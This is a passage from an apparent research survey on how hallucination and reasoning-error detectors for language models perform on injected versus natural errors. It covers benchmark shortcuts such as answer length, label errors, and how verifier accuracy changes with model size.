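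The detector flagged between 51 and 433 of the 1,485 sentences in the real output of each of eight translation systems. The sentences had no human labels, so the number of correct flags is unknown. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke expect that the detector flagged too many, partly because they set the threshold on data in which half the sentences were flawed. The training labels also treated some harmless synonyms, such as "stated" for "said", as hallucinations.

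The argument applies less clearly to logic. Inferring that a rod is metal because it conducts electricity is the same fallacy whether a program inserted it or a model made it unprompted. But the surrounding reasoning may differ, since in the natural case it may contain the misunderstanding that led to the fallacy.

### Real mistakes in peer reviews

In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) used labelled real errors to test whether training on constructed errors carries over. They studied hallucinations in peer reviews of machine-learning papers, defined as claims that the reviewed paper contradicts or does not support. To construct errors, they defined 205 error types in nine categories and had Qwen3-32B rewrite sentences from real reviews to contain them. The same model then compared each new sentence with the original, and the team discarded those that kept the original meaning. They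 trained Qwen models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters as detectors on this material.

The detectors might have learned only how Qwen writes errors. To check, the team had Mistral-Small-3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B inject the errors into new test sets. The table gives the 32-billion-parameter detector's F1 scores, in per cent, for deciding whether a whole review contains a hallucination. The reviews came from two conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR.

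| Model that injected the test errors | NeurIPS 2024 | ICLR 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, as in training | 89.8 | 89.1 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 91.7 | 89.2 |

The scores hardly changed, so the detector did not depend much on one model's style. *Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection* (2024) had already reported that detectors trained on synthetic hallucinations can still work when the generator changes. But Lin and colleagues' three injectors all followed the same list of error types and the same instructions, so the results provide little evidence about whether the errors are realistic.

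To build a test set of natural errors, two experts read 1,161 real NeurIPS reviews without seeing any detector's output and found hallucinations in 20 of them. Each review counts as one example. Lin and colleagues then ran several untrained models and detectors trained only on errors injected into ICLR reviews.

| Detector | Flawed reviews caught (of 20) | False alarms (of 1,141) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
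| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 14 | 388 | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained | 16 | 264 | 5.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 19 | 337 | 5.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | 20 | 252 | 7.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, untrained | 20 | 376 | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompted | 17 | 3 | 85.0% |

The trained 32-billion-parameter detector caught every flawed review, with a false-alarm rate of 22.1%. Its precision is low because real hallucinations are rare. If half the reviews were flawed, its precision would be 82% at the same miss and false-alarm rates. It could still be useful for screening, since an editor would have 272 reviews to check instead of 1,161.

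A detector that catches all 20 flawed reviews may still miss 10% or more of such reviews in general. With a 10% miss rate, it would catch all 20 about 12% of the time, and with a 14% miss rate, about 5% of the time. The larger model had already caught 19 before training, so these cases don't show that training helped it find errors. The reduction in false alarms is better established, with 85 fewer for the larger model and 124 fewer for the smaller one. Training on injected errors therefore helped with real reviews mainly by making the detectors less likely to reject sound ones.

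The test with injected errors also made the detectors look better than they were. On NeurIPS reviews with injected errors, the false-alarm rates inferred from the reported scores were about 11% for the trained 7-billion-parameter detector and 13% for the 32-billion-parameter one. On real reviews, they were 23% and 22%. One possible reason is that the team injected errors only into reviews that agreed well with the meta-review, the summary that accompanies the final decision. Real reviews are messier, and some of the false alarms came from reviewers quoting exaggerated claims from the paper under review.

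The two models also had similar F1 scores on the injected errors, 88% for the smaller and 86% for the larger. On the real reviews, the larger model caught four more of the 20 flawed cases. This difference could be due to chance, or the injected test may have been too easy to show a benefit of size.

The study has limited relevance to logical errors. Only one of its nine categories is "reasoning error". When the experts examined 200 flagged passages from a larger set of reviews, they confirmed 11 hallucinations and classed one as a reasoning error. In that case, the reviewer had written that a method minimises a quantity it actually maximises, which is a misreading of the paper rather than an invalid inference. People wrote these reviews, so the results concern human mistakes rather than those of models.

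### Shortcuts that also work on natural errors

A verifier may succeed on real errors by using a shortcut learned from its training data, without having learned to recognise bad reasoning. *RXSynth* (2026) found an example in Java programs. Models trained to tell code with constructed bugs from its repaired version could also do so for real bugs they had not seen.

Real repairs usually make the code longer. A simple rule based on this growth, with no training, reached 84.7% accuracy and beat the trained code models CodeBERT and CodeT5. On the 36 pairs where the repair did not lengthen the code, both models fell to about chance. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed above 94% on those pairs, so the bugs were still detectable. These models are much larger and were trained very differently, so the comparison cannot show whether CodeBERT and CodeT5 failed because of their size or their data. The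 results do show that a natural test set can hide a shortcut unless it includes enough cases where the shortcut fails.

### The same detector on both kinds of error

A developer might also use injected errors only to test a verifier. *OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on how well such a test predicts performance on natural errors. The paper's system checks the work of language models that turn a problem described in words, such as planning deliveries at the lowest cost, into a mathematical model and then into code. It uses differently prompted copies of DeepSeek-V3.2, a 685-billion-parameter model, with no special training, to examine the goal, variables, constraints and code. A fixed procedure then ranks and filters their findings.

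The first test contained 1,266 pieces of work with one injected error each. OptArgus's first finding was in the right broad category in 76.7% of cases and matched the exact error type in 40.3%. The second test contained 6,292 natural outputs from thirteen models given 484 problems each. On these, OptArgus had an F1 of 61.7% for deciding whether an output contained any error. About a third of the outputs were flawed, so a detector that flagged every output would have had an F1 of about 50%.

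These figures do not measure the size of the drop from injected to natural errors, because the verifier has to identify what is wrong with work known to be flawed in the first test, but decide whether anything is wrong in the second.

The injected and natural errors were also annotated differently. For the injected errors, the exact type was known in advance, and experts checked that each edit had produced it. For the natural outputs, experts judged whether the work was correct and marked which of four broad categories of error it contained, allowing more than one per output. If the code copied a mistake from the mathematical model, the experts did not count it again as a coding error. Li and colleagues did not label exact types in the natural outputs because this would have been expensive and the boundaries between similar types were hard to apply consistently. Their data therefore cannot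 be used to compare miss rates on injected and natural errors for each exact type.

The injected and natural errors also differed in their mix of types. The target for the injected set was 30 examples of each type, however common the type was in practice, and 25 of the 83 types could not be injected cleanly into any of the available problems. The natural mix varied by model. Coding errors appeared in 82% of Qwen3-4B's outputs but only 12% of Qwen3-32B's. The larger model more often defined the variables wrongly, for instance by allowing fractions where only whole numbers make sense, and 39% of its outputs had an error in this category. A verifier that is good at checking code but poor at checking variables would have a much lower miss rate on the smaller model's errors.

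The test on injected errors was also an unreliable guide to which version of the system was best. A single-prompt detector put its first finding in the right category in 72.3% of the injected cases, compared with 63.6% for OptArgus without its final ranking and filtering. On the natural outputs, the single-prompt detector did worse, with an F1 score of 52.1% compared with 59.1%. Part of this reversal comes from the different measures, since poor ranking hurts the accuracy of the first finding more than it hurts the decision about whether an error exists.

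Another version had all four specialists examine every case. This raised the score on injected errors from 76.7% to 78.8% but lowered the average F1 across the four categories of natural error from 51.2% to 49.9%. A developer who looked only at the injected errors would have preferred this version, although it needed more than twice as many specialist calls.

*LibreEval*, a dataset from the AI evaluation company Arize, also contains both kinds of error. Language models answered questions about web documents, either under an ordinary prompt or under one that told them to hallucinate. Judge models with no special training had an average recall 22.2% lower on the hallucinations from the ordinary prompt than on the deliberate ones. Some of the deliberate ones were blatant. In one, a database service was available in over 115 regions according to the source, and the model invented plans for 40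 more, along with two partnerships and regulatory delays.

The labels came from a majority vote of three language models, not from experts, and disagreements over the labels were more than four times as likely for ordinary answers. Some of the judges' apparent misses may therefore be labeling errors.

### Injected errors that closely match a model's own

All these results could have arisen because the constructed errors imitated natural errors poorly. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* tests a case where the imitation was very close. Its aim was to teach models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to notice and fix their own mistakes while solving four-digit multiplications and small Sudoku puzzles.

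The researchers first examined the multiplication mistakes such models made, such as dropping a carry, and wrote a program to imitate them. In a fifth of the training solutions, the program replaced one or more correct steps with wrong ones. After each wrong step, the solution continued with "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. The models learned to predict the admission and the correction, but training skipped the wrong step so that they would not learn to make it.

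To measure how well the injected errors matched natural ones, the researchers collected 100 multiplication solutions in which a model had made an error. They then ran the program 10,000 times from the point just before each error. It reproduced the exact error at least once in 95.3% of cases for Qwen2.5-Math, 99.0% for Gemma 3 and 96.0% for Llama 3.2. In about 70% of the Qwen solutions, the program had more than a 15% chance of reproducing the model's error.

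Even so, the training improved accuracy on multiplication by less than 5 percentage points. On Sudoku, Qwen and Llama gained about 10 points and Gemma gained nothing. To find out why, the researchers cut off solutions right after the first error and had the trained models continue. The natural errors came from a version of the same model trained only on correct solutions. The table shows how often the models recognised each kind of error.

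| Model and task | Injected errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

Recognising an error did not always lead to fixing it. In multiplication, Qwen corrected 99% of the injected errors but only 40% of the natural ones. It repeated the wrong step in a quarter of the cases where it failed to correct a natural error.

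The paper's explanation is that a model's own errors depend on their context. The program can produce the same wrong sum as the model, but in training it often puts wrong sums where the model would have calculated correctly. There, a model could detect the error by comparing the step with what it would have written itself. This would fail on its own errors, because it would write the same wrong step again. The repeated mistakes fit this explanation, although the experiment did not test it directly. In the formula's terms, the injected data contained the right types of error, but the miss rate within a type was much higher for the natural examples.

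Another possible explanation was that checking a multiplication step is about as hard as doing it. The researchers added Sudoku because its moves are easy to check, and the problem remained. But they measured the match between injected and natural errors only for multiplication, so the fall from 94% to 8% on Sudoku may partly reflect a poorer match.

A separate verifier may not have this weakness. If it is built on a different backbone, it may calculate correctly where the solver goes wrong, and the solver's error will then look as unexpected as an injected one. The risk is greater when the solver and verifier are copies of the same model. The task was also unusual because the models had to interrupt their own solution at the next step instead of judging a finished one. Training on inserted bugs did help CriticGPT find natural ones in a more ordinary setting.

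The study leaves two more questions open for verifiers. The researchers did not count needless corrections, so their recognition rates could hide differences in false alarms. They also did not train the same models in the same way on labelled examples of their own errors, so it is unclear how much of the failure came from using constructed errors and how much from this method of teaching self-correction.

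A theoretical result helps explain why a close match between synthetic and real data may still be insufficient. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) studies classifiers in general. If synthetic data cover every kind of real input, a classifier should not be able to remain accurate on synthetic data and inaccurate on real data as the synthetic set grows, because the correct labels would conflict with its mistakes. But this guarantee applies to very large amounts of data. The paper also reports an experiment with limited data, in which classifiers were deliberately trained to be right on synthetic examples and wrong on real ones. This largely succeeded, and synthetic scores alone would not have revealed the problem. Ordinary training doesn't aim for this outcome, and it tended to produce models whose error rates on synthetic and real data rose and fell together. Synthetic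 scores therefore give some indication of real performance, but it is still necessary to measure performance on real data.

### Comparing the two kinds of training data

A direct comparison would require training the same verifier separately on natural errors, on an equal number of injected errors, and on a mixture of the same total size. The sound answers and label quality would have to match across the three sets. The test would use natural errors from models that had supplied none of the training data. Lin and colleagues had only 20 confirmed natural cases, too few for this comparison. Arize trained on a mixture, but not on each kind separately. In its English data, 15,600 hallucinations came from prompts that asked for them and only 1,984 from ordinary answers, so natural errors made up 11% of the hallucinations.

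Tang and colleagues' experiment on critics for mathematics comes closer. Training on unaided critiques of other models' real solutions gave a correction accuracy about 6 points higher than training the same backbone on injected bugs. But the bugs were crude, and the experiment did not test a mixture of the two sets or match them in every other respect.

Mixing constructed and natural errors in the training data can also work, at least when the natural data have poor labels, as Pisano and Navigli found with their planning steps. Chi and Wang trained on symbolic errors without any natural ones, and the training still carried over to ProcessBench to some extent.

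The main advantage of injected errors is that they are cheap, which a comparison of equal numbers of injected and natural errors ignores. *On A Scale From 1 to 5* (2024) argues that developers of real applications can rarely collect enough natural hallucinations, especially at an early stage, and that testing on synthetic ones is better than not testing. For the cost of having experts label one solution in Hard2Verify, a developer can generate many injected errors. A comparison at equal cost could therefore favour injection even if each natural error improved the verifier more.

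If only a few natural errors are available, they may be more useful for testing than for training. A few dozen labelled cases would add almost nothing to a training set of thousands, but they could be enough to detect a large rise in the miss rate. Labelled sound answers from ordinary use are just as important and much easier to find. With a few hundred of them, Lin and colleagues could have found that their detectors' false-alarm rates roughly doubled on real reviews, and could have adjusted the threshold before using the detectors.

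## How test sets change the apparent ability of a verifier

Lin and colleagues' detectors did worse on real reviews although nothing in the detectors themselves had changed. Belikova and Rykov argue that a score always describes a detector and a benchmark together, and they express this in a formula. Slightly simplified, it is

S(d; B) = average of μ(ℓ̂, ℓ) over the examples in B, where ℓ̂ = Π(d(x, y, E))

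The verifier reads an input, an answer and any evidence the benchmark supplies. Its output is then converted into the form the benchmark requires. For example, a threshold might turn a 62% probability of error into the verdict "flawed". The metric compares this verdict with the benchmark's label. A developer can therefore change the score without changing the verifier, by choosing different examples, labels, thresholds or metrics.

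Belikova and Rykov show that the same marks can score higher or lower depending on the metric and on how the reference is built. They used 154 answers in which several people had marked the hallucinated passages, treating one person's marks as a prediction and scoring them against everyone else's. When the reference was the text that most of the others had marked, a metric requiring identical boundaries gave 0.288, and one accepting any mark inside a reference passage gave 0.410. When the reference was all the text that anyone else had marked, the first score fell to 0.071 and the second rose to 0.750.

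### The same judges on natural and injected errors

A benchmark's provenance affects which examples enter the average. Belikova and Rykov consider natural benchmarks closest to ordinary use. Semi-natural benchmarks overrepresent whatever failure their builders provoked, and synthetic ones reflect the procedure that made the errors. This is an argument about how benchmarks work. Their experiment concerns only metrics and does not measure how much provenance changes a score.

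*HaluEval-Wild* (2024) shows how selection can shape a semi-natural test. It started from about 100,000 conversations with ChatGPT, in which replies containing phrases such as "I'm sorry, but" often followed difficult questions. It trained a classifier to find such questions and got an initial pool of 8,067. Answers to these questions mostly test a verifier on topics where an early ChatGPT hedged, but current models may fail on other topics.

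*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026, a different team from CompassVerifier's) roughly measures the effect of provenance. It compares five decision models with gpt-6-sol, a general-purpose OpenAI model, on 9,852 items covering five types of hallucination. A decision model chooses among fixed verdicts and returns a probability for each, without writing any text.

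Two of these types, factual contradictions and fabrications, came from the same two datasets. HADTest contains answers into which GPT-4o inserted one factual error. Belikova and Rykov class the other dataset, FAVABench, as synthetic too. But Liu, Xue and colleagues describe it as answers by ChatGPT and Llama in which people marked the errors, which would make it natural. The table shows balanced accuracy in per cent.

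| Judge | Contradictions, natural | Contradictions, injected | Fabrications, natural | Fabrications, injected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jev | 66.6 | 75.0 | 70.6 | 87.3 |
| d1 | 58.4 | 72.8 | 54.9 | 87.6 |
| clef | 62.7 | 72.7 | 57.7 | 85.4 |
| pplx | 65.2 | 76.8 | 63.8 | 94.8 |
| gpt-6-luna | 65.6 | 73.0 | 68.5 | 86.3 |
| gpt-6-sol | 67.3 | 80.4 | 68.4 | 92.6 |

Every judge scored higher on the injected errors in HADTest than on the natural errors in FAVABench, by 7 to 14 points on contradictions and 17 to 33 on fabrications. But five of the six judges missed fewer natural contradictions than injected ones, and scored lower on the natural ones only because they raised more false alarms. These five flagged 27–63% of the sound answers in FAVABench, compared with 5–27% in HADTest. For fabrications, every judge had a higher miss rate on the natural errors.

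The comparison does not isolate the effect of provenance, because the datasets also differ in subject, answer length and labels. FAVABench's definition of fabrication includes subjective and unverifiable claims, and pplx caught only 35% of these. But it also caught only 67% of the plainly invented details in FAVABench, compared with 92% of the fabrications in HADTest, so differing definitions do not explain the whole gap.

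### Contradictions in documents and reasoning

Of the study's five types, logical inconsistency is the closest to the errors this report examines. The judges had to decide whether any parts of a text contradicted each other or whether its conclusion conflicted with its premises. These criteria exclude logical errors that involve no contradiction, such as "The rod conducts electricity, so it is made of metal."

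The 1,646 items came from two datasets. ContraDoc supplied 891 news stories, encyclopedia articles and works of fiction, and its builders inserted a contradiction into 449 of them. ROSCOE supplied 755 step-by-step solutions to questions, of which annotators marked 89 as contradictory. Liu, Xue and colleagues do not state who wrote these solutions, but nothing in their description suggests that anyone inserted the errors. Even if the ROSCOE errors are natural, 83% of the flawed items are synthetic.

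| Judge | ContraDoc | ROSCOE | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| jev | 68.5 | 57.7 | 69.0 |
| d1 | 58.9 | 59.7 | 58.5 |
| clef | 62.9 | 64.5 | 61.3 |
| pplx | 75.0 | 67.2 | 73.3 |
| gpt-6-luna | 68.2 | 61.1 | 67.0 |
| gpt-6-sol | 77.7 | 65.2 | 77.1 |

On the combined test, gpt-6-sol scored 3.9 points higher than pplx, the best decision model. This lead came entirely from the inserted contradictions. On the reasoning chains, pplx scored 2 points higher, but with only 89 flawed chains this difference could easily be due to chance. Both models missed most of the flawed chains (58% for pplx and 63% for gpt-6-sol). Judging all the items cost about $4.48 with gpt-6-sol and $0.03 with pplx.

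In ContraDoc, the method of inserting a contradiction greatly affected how often the judges caught it. ContraDoc added a contradictory sentence to 178 documents and replaced an existing sentence with one in 271. The table shows the percentage of each kind that four of the judges caught.

| Judge | Sentence added | Sentence replaced |
|---|---|---|
| pplx | 91 | 32 |
| jev | 84 | 29 |
| gpt-6-luna | 73 | 25 |
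| gpt-6-sol | 93 | 53 |

Contradictions made by adding a sentence may be easier to detect than those made by replacing one. An added sentence leaves the original statement in place, so the two may conflict directly. A replacement can remove the statement it most obviously contradicts, so the judge has to find a conflict with something else in the document. The two groups may also differ in the kinds of contradiction they contain, which could affect detection because the judges caught 83–90% of errors involving negation or numbers but only 26–40% of those involving a person's perspective or emotions.

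The choice of method also determines which model looks better. On ContraDoc's sound documents, pplx had a false-alarm rate of 5% and gpt-6-sol 13%. If the builders had only added sentences, balanced accuracy would have been about 93% for pplx and about 90% for gpt-6-sol. With replacements only, it would have been about 64% for pplx and about 70% for gpt-6-sol. Two synthetic tests of the same type of error in the same kinds of documents could thus lead someone to conclude either that the cheap model was good enough or that it was clearly worse.

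The ROSCOE results vary just as much with the source of the questions. On chains of school arithmetic, the same four judges scored between 67% and 84%. Liu, Xue and colleagues describe every judge as close to chance on chains from the other three sources. That fits gpt-6-sol, which scored 53%, 61% and 48%, but pplx reached 57%, 63% and 68%.

Some of these apparent misses may come from the labels. ROSCOE's annotators answered a question about both contradictions and incoherent reasoning, while the judges were prompted to look only for contradictions. A judge that correctly found no contradiction in an incoherent chain would be scored as missing an error.

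The study also combined three decision models in sequence, with each passing the items it was least confident about to the next. This improved detection of factual errors and of claims unsupported by a source. For logical inconsistency, every setting that passed items on lowered the score, and the models often failed on the same items. Of the logical inconsistency items that pplx or gpt-6-sol misjudged, half were misjudged by both, compared with 13% for unsupported claims.

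These results are weak evidence about the effects of model size or training data, because the study controlled neither. The developers have not published the sizes of four of the six models. The other two, clef and pplx, both have 27 billion parameters, yet they scored 61.3% and 73.3%. Parameter count can't explain this difference, but the backbone, the training data or the threshold could. On ContraDoc, clef flagged only 1% of the sound documents and missed 73% of the flawed ones, so a lower threshold might have raised its score considerably.

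### Scores pooled over unlike sources

In the logical inconsistency table, jev's balanced accuracy is higher on the combined data than on either dataset alone, while d1 and clef score lower on the combined data than on either one. ContraDoc supplied 83% of the flawed items and ROSCOE supplied 60% of the sound ones, so the combined score depends mainly on ContraDoc for misses and on ROSCOE for false alarms. This mix raised jev's score because jev missed errors less often in ContraDoc than in ROSCOE and raised false alarms less often in ROSCOE than in ContraDoc.

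Pooling can also raise the score of a detector that recognises where an example came from. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found this in results on RAGTruth, even though its errors are natural. They examined ReDeEP, a leading detector that uses the internal signals of the model writing the answer, and measured its AUC, which is how well a detector ranks flawed answers above sound ones.

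For answers by Llama 2 7B, ReDeEP had an AUC of 0.73 on the whole test set, where 0.5 is chance. It scored lower within each of the three tasks: 0.64 on answering questions, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on descriptions of businesses. The overall score was higher because the tasks had different error rates. About 86% of the business descriptions were flawed, compared with roughly half of the other answers, so a detector can rank most flawed answers above most sound ones just by giving every business description a high score.

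To confirm this, Dubanowska and colleagues tested a rule that flags every business description and nothing else. Its AUC was 0.712, compared with 0.733 and 0.746 for the two published versions of ReDeEP. The business data also come in a distinctive machine-readable format, and a simple classifier could identify this task perfectly from the model's internal signals. A verifier that reads the text could recognise the format at least as easily.

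Five detectors trained or tuned on RAGTruth had AUCs of 0.70 to 0.80 on that dataset, but only 0.48 to 0.55, close to chance, on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. Dubanowska and colleagues recommend comparing every detector with simple rules based on features of the training set, and testing it on a dataset that was not used to train or tune it. They do not blame RAGTruth itself, and the RAGTruth paper reported results separately for each task.

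Even within one natural corpus, the result can depend on which models wrote the answers. Across RAGTruth, pplx and gpt-6-sol had the same balanced accuracy, 82.7%, although pplx mostly missed errors and gpt-6-sol mostly raised false alarms. Pplx scored higher on answers by Llama 2 (85% against 78%) and Mistral (85% against 81%). On answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, it scored only 54% against 80% for gpt-6-sol, a failure that a test made entirely of weaker models' answers would not have revealed. If pplx's false-alarm rate on the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answers was close to its overall rate of 3%, it caught only about one in nine of the flawed ones.

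Older natural benchmarks may therefore be too easy. *Chainpoll* (2023), a paper from Galileo, a company that sells hallucination detection, examined SummEval, a collection of news summaries by 24 models. Many of the flawed summaries came from a few weak models whose text was almost incoherent. A detector could do well without comparing the summaries to the news stories, just by measuring how improbable their wording was under a modern language model. A published method based on this measure performed well on SummEval but near chance on ChatGPT's answers to other tasks.

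### Length as a shortcut

In HaluEval, a widely used synthetic benchmark, answer length is a much cruder clue. Its builders asked ChatGPT to produce hallucinated answers and mixed them with sound ones. According to *Chainpoll*, the hallucinated answers in its question-answering part average 66 characters and the sound ones 14. About 90% of the sound answers have fewer than 25 characters, but only 5% of the hallucinated ones do. A rule that ignores the content of the question and answer and flags every answer of 25 characters or more would have a miss rate of 5%, a false-alarm rate of 10% and a balanced accuracy of 92.5%.

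A small verifier trained on data similar to HaluEval could easily learn to judge answers by their length. It would then appear to match a large model on HaluEval but fail on errors that leave an answer's length unchanged, such as a reversed inference. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) found a length difference in newer data too. Across 15,443 pairs of answers to the same questions about company finances, the hallucinated answers averaged 76.5 words and the faithful ones 35.0.

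However, a link between length and errors does not always come from how the test was built. In ordinary answers, a longer text contains more claims that could be wrong. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) studied short factual answers that Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B had written without being told to make mistakes. Length alone gave AUCs of 0.67 and 0.69. The average length over ten attempts at each question gave 0.72 and 0.71, close to the 0.77 and 0.73 from semantic entropy, a much more elaborate method that measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning. In *HalluCXR* (2026), length predicted hallucinations in models' descriptions of chest X-rays with an AUC of 0.78.

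A verifier that relies on length can be useful for screening ordinary answers, but length cannot show whether a step follows from the one before. Researchers testing for logical errors should therefore control for length, or at least report how well length alone performs.

One check is to compare verifiers only on answers of similar length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) divided its test answers into four equal-sized groups by length. A detector that reads a model's internal signals beat an ordinary judge model in every group, with AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98 against 0.89 to 0.97, so a difference in how they responded to length could not explain its overall lead. This check controls only for length, so it would not remove a cue like the "Would you like..." formula that Ivanov and colleagues found in their own data.

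A clue can also make errors harder to detect. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) grouped factual questions by how often the names in the question and the answer occur together in text. When the association was strong, models gave wrong answers more confidently and every detection method tested did worse. Most methods were barely better than chance on the questions with the strongest associations. These methods would look more reliable than they are on a test set with few such questions.

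### Wrong and ambiguous labels

Labels can create a shortcut even when the answers contain none. Many studies of short factual answers labelled them using ROUGE, which measures how much wording an answer shares with a reference. Suppose the question is when *Pride and Prejudice* was written and the reference is "1813". A full sentence giving that year scores poorly because of its extra words, so it is labelled a "hallucination".

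*The Illusion of Progress* reports that length alone detected the Mistral answers that ROUGE labeled as hallucinations with an average AUC of 0.91. When a judge model labeled the same answers by comparing meanings, the AUC was 0.64. Several published detectors also lost much of their apparent ability when the labels changed, and some of them correlated strongly with length.

Human labels can also distort comparisons between small and large verifiers. Seo and colleagues combined 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks. To find doubtful labels, they ran four large models on the examples and kept those where at least one model disagreed with the label. They then used three judge prompts to check whether the model that disagreed had covered the whole statement and reasoned soundly. Two of the researchers examined the cases that passed all three.

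This left 344 cases for people to read. The label was wrong in 117 of them (6.7% of the full set), and another 159 (9.1%) were ambiguous, including one that depended on knowing that "Red Devils" is a nickname of the football club Manchester United. The remaining 68 were mistakes by the models. These shares are minimums, since nobody read the other 1,405 examples. They also do not describe the original benchmarks, because the team had already filtered out unverifiable statements and rebalanced the labels.

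Correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous cases changed the ranking of nine models. MiniCheck, a 7-billion-parameter model trained for this task, fell from second place to fifth. Its F1 score went from 0.7 points above that of OpenAI's much more expensive o1 to 4.2 points below it (81.2 against 85.4). The original labels could have led a reader to conclude that a specialised small model no longer needed more capacity.

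The cleaning may have favoured large models. The researchers looked only at cases where at least one of four large models disagreed with the label, so they could not find wrong labels that matched all four models' verdicts. They left those four out of the ranking, but other large models probably make similar judgements. The selection also helps explain why o1 scored only 9.4 on the ambiguous cases, below Llama 3.1 8B at 13.5 and MiniCheck at 30.9. These cases were in the set because a large model had argued convincingly against the original label, and o1 probably often reached the same verdict as that model.

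Changing the prompt affected the scores about as much as the cleaning affected the gap between models. Seo and colleagues gave each general-purpose model nine worked examples before the question. This improved the scores of 11 of the 12 models, raising o1 from 85.4 to 88.7 and Llama 3.1 8B from 67.2 to 73.9. Earlier studies often compared trained verifiers only with large models that received no examples, which made the trained verifiers look more competitive.

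On the cleaned test, the synthetic multi-step examples described earlier raised the overall score of an 8-billion-parameter verifier from 81.1 to 83.8. This verifier had learned to give its verdict both directly and after writing out reasoning, which it learned to do by imitating a 405-billion-parameter model. When it was trained on the same examples with direct verdicts only, it scored 80.9, no better than without the new data. Part of the gain therefore came from distillation. Even the improved verifier remained 4.9 points behind o1 with worked examples.

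## Model size with the training data held fixed

Seo and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter verifier still trailed o1 after they had improved its training data and cleaned the test. Size may not explain that gap, because o1 was also trained differently and reasons at length before it answers. Comparing how several sizes of one model family judge the same answers is a closer test of the effect of size. Models in a family share a design and most of their training data, but the match isn't exact because developers sometimes train the small ones on the large ones' outputs.

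### Judges that see the right answer

*SLMJury* makes this comparison for 16 general-purpose models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Phi-4 families. A strong model and a weaker one first answered questions from eight datasets on mathematics, science and everyday reasoning. Each judge then gave 64,824 verdicts on these answers, either in a single word or after writing out its reasoning. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts for three of the families.

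| Judge | One-word verdict | Verdict after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 67.9 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 84.1 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 87.6 | 87.8 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 89.0 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 89.5 | 87.9 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 43.2 | 65.5 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 79.8 | 81.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 86.8 | 83.7 |
| Phi-4-mini, 3.8 billion | 88.2 | 87.6 |
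| Phi-4, 14 billion | 89.6 | 87.2 |

Larger models are much better judges up to about 4 billion parameters, but increasing size further helps very little. The paper concludes that the range of subjects a judge can handle matters more than its size, because the best judges score 92–97% on mathematics but only 76–80% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text.

The test's design partly explains this plateau. The judges saw the official answer, and in some datasets the official reasoning too, so they were mostly matching answers. On GSM8K, the smallest Qwen3 model scored 89.2% with one-word verdicts, but a judge that accepted every answer would have scored about 89%, because the two answering models were right that often on average.

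Most of the best judges' errors were misses (60–65%), so their miss rates were probably far higher than their false-alarm rates. For illustration, suppose a quarter of all the answers were wrong. Phi-4 gave the wrong verdict in about 10.5% of cases. If 62% of those errors were misses, it would have accepted 26% of the wrong answers and rejected 5% of the right ones.

### Judges that don't

The results differ when the judge has no reference answer. *JudgeBoard* (Bi, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave judges only a question and a worked answer. For competition mathematics, the answers came from GPT-4o-mini, and about half of them were correct. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers that each judge detected.

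| Judge | Algebra | Number theory | Counting and probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 2.2 | 6.4 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 15.1 | 11.1 | 16.1 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 28.0 | 49.2 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 12.9 | 23.8 | 35.6 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 34.4 | 36.5 | 50.6 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 51.6 | 77.8 | 78.2 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 32.3 | 55.6 | 54.0 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 36.6 | 57.1 | 57.5 |
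| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 39.8 | 60.3 | 62.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 3.2 | 3.2 | 6.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 5.4 | 9.3 | 13.8 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 21.5 | 27.0 | 41.4 |

Increasing Qwen3's size from 14 to 32 billion parameters raised its catch rate by 17 to 41 points. When given the official answer, the 4- and 14-billion-parameter versions were within half a point of each other on problems from the same dataset. Answer-matching results are therefore weak evidence of how much size helps a model find errors by itself.

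The effect of size is still uneven. Qwen3's 8-billion version did worse than its 4-billion version on all three topics, and Bi and colleagues don't explain why. Gemma 3 gained only 5 to 8 points from a nearly sevenfold increase in size. Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters caught more wrong answers than Llama 3 with 70 billion. Its overall accuracy was also higher, so it wasn't just rejecting more answers. Each topic had fewer than 100 wrong answers, but the difference went the same way on all three. The differences between these two families, which include their training data, together mattered more here than a 17-fold difference in size.

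### Why a larger verifier can miss more errors

A larger verifier can be more accurate overall and still accept more wrong answers. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found this pattern in a study of 37 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The nine test sets covered mathematics, logic puzzles, science and general knowledge, and the verifiers had no reference answers.

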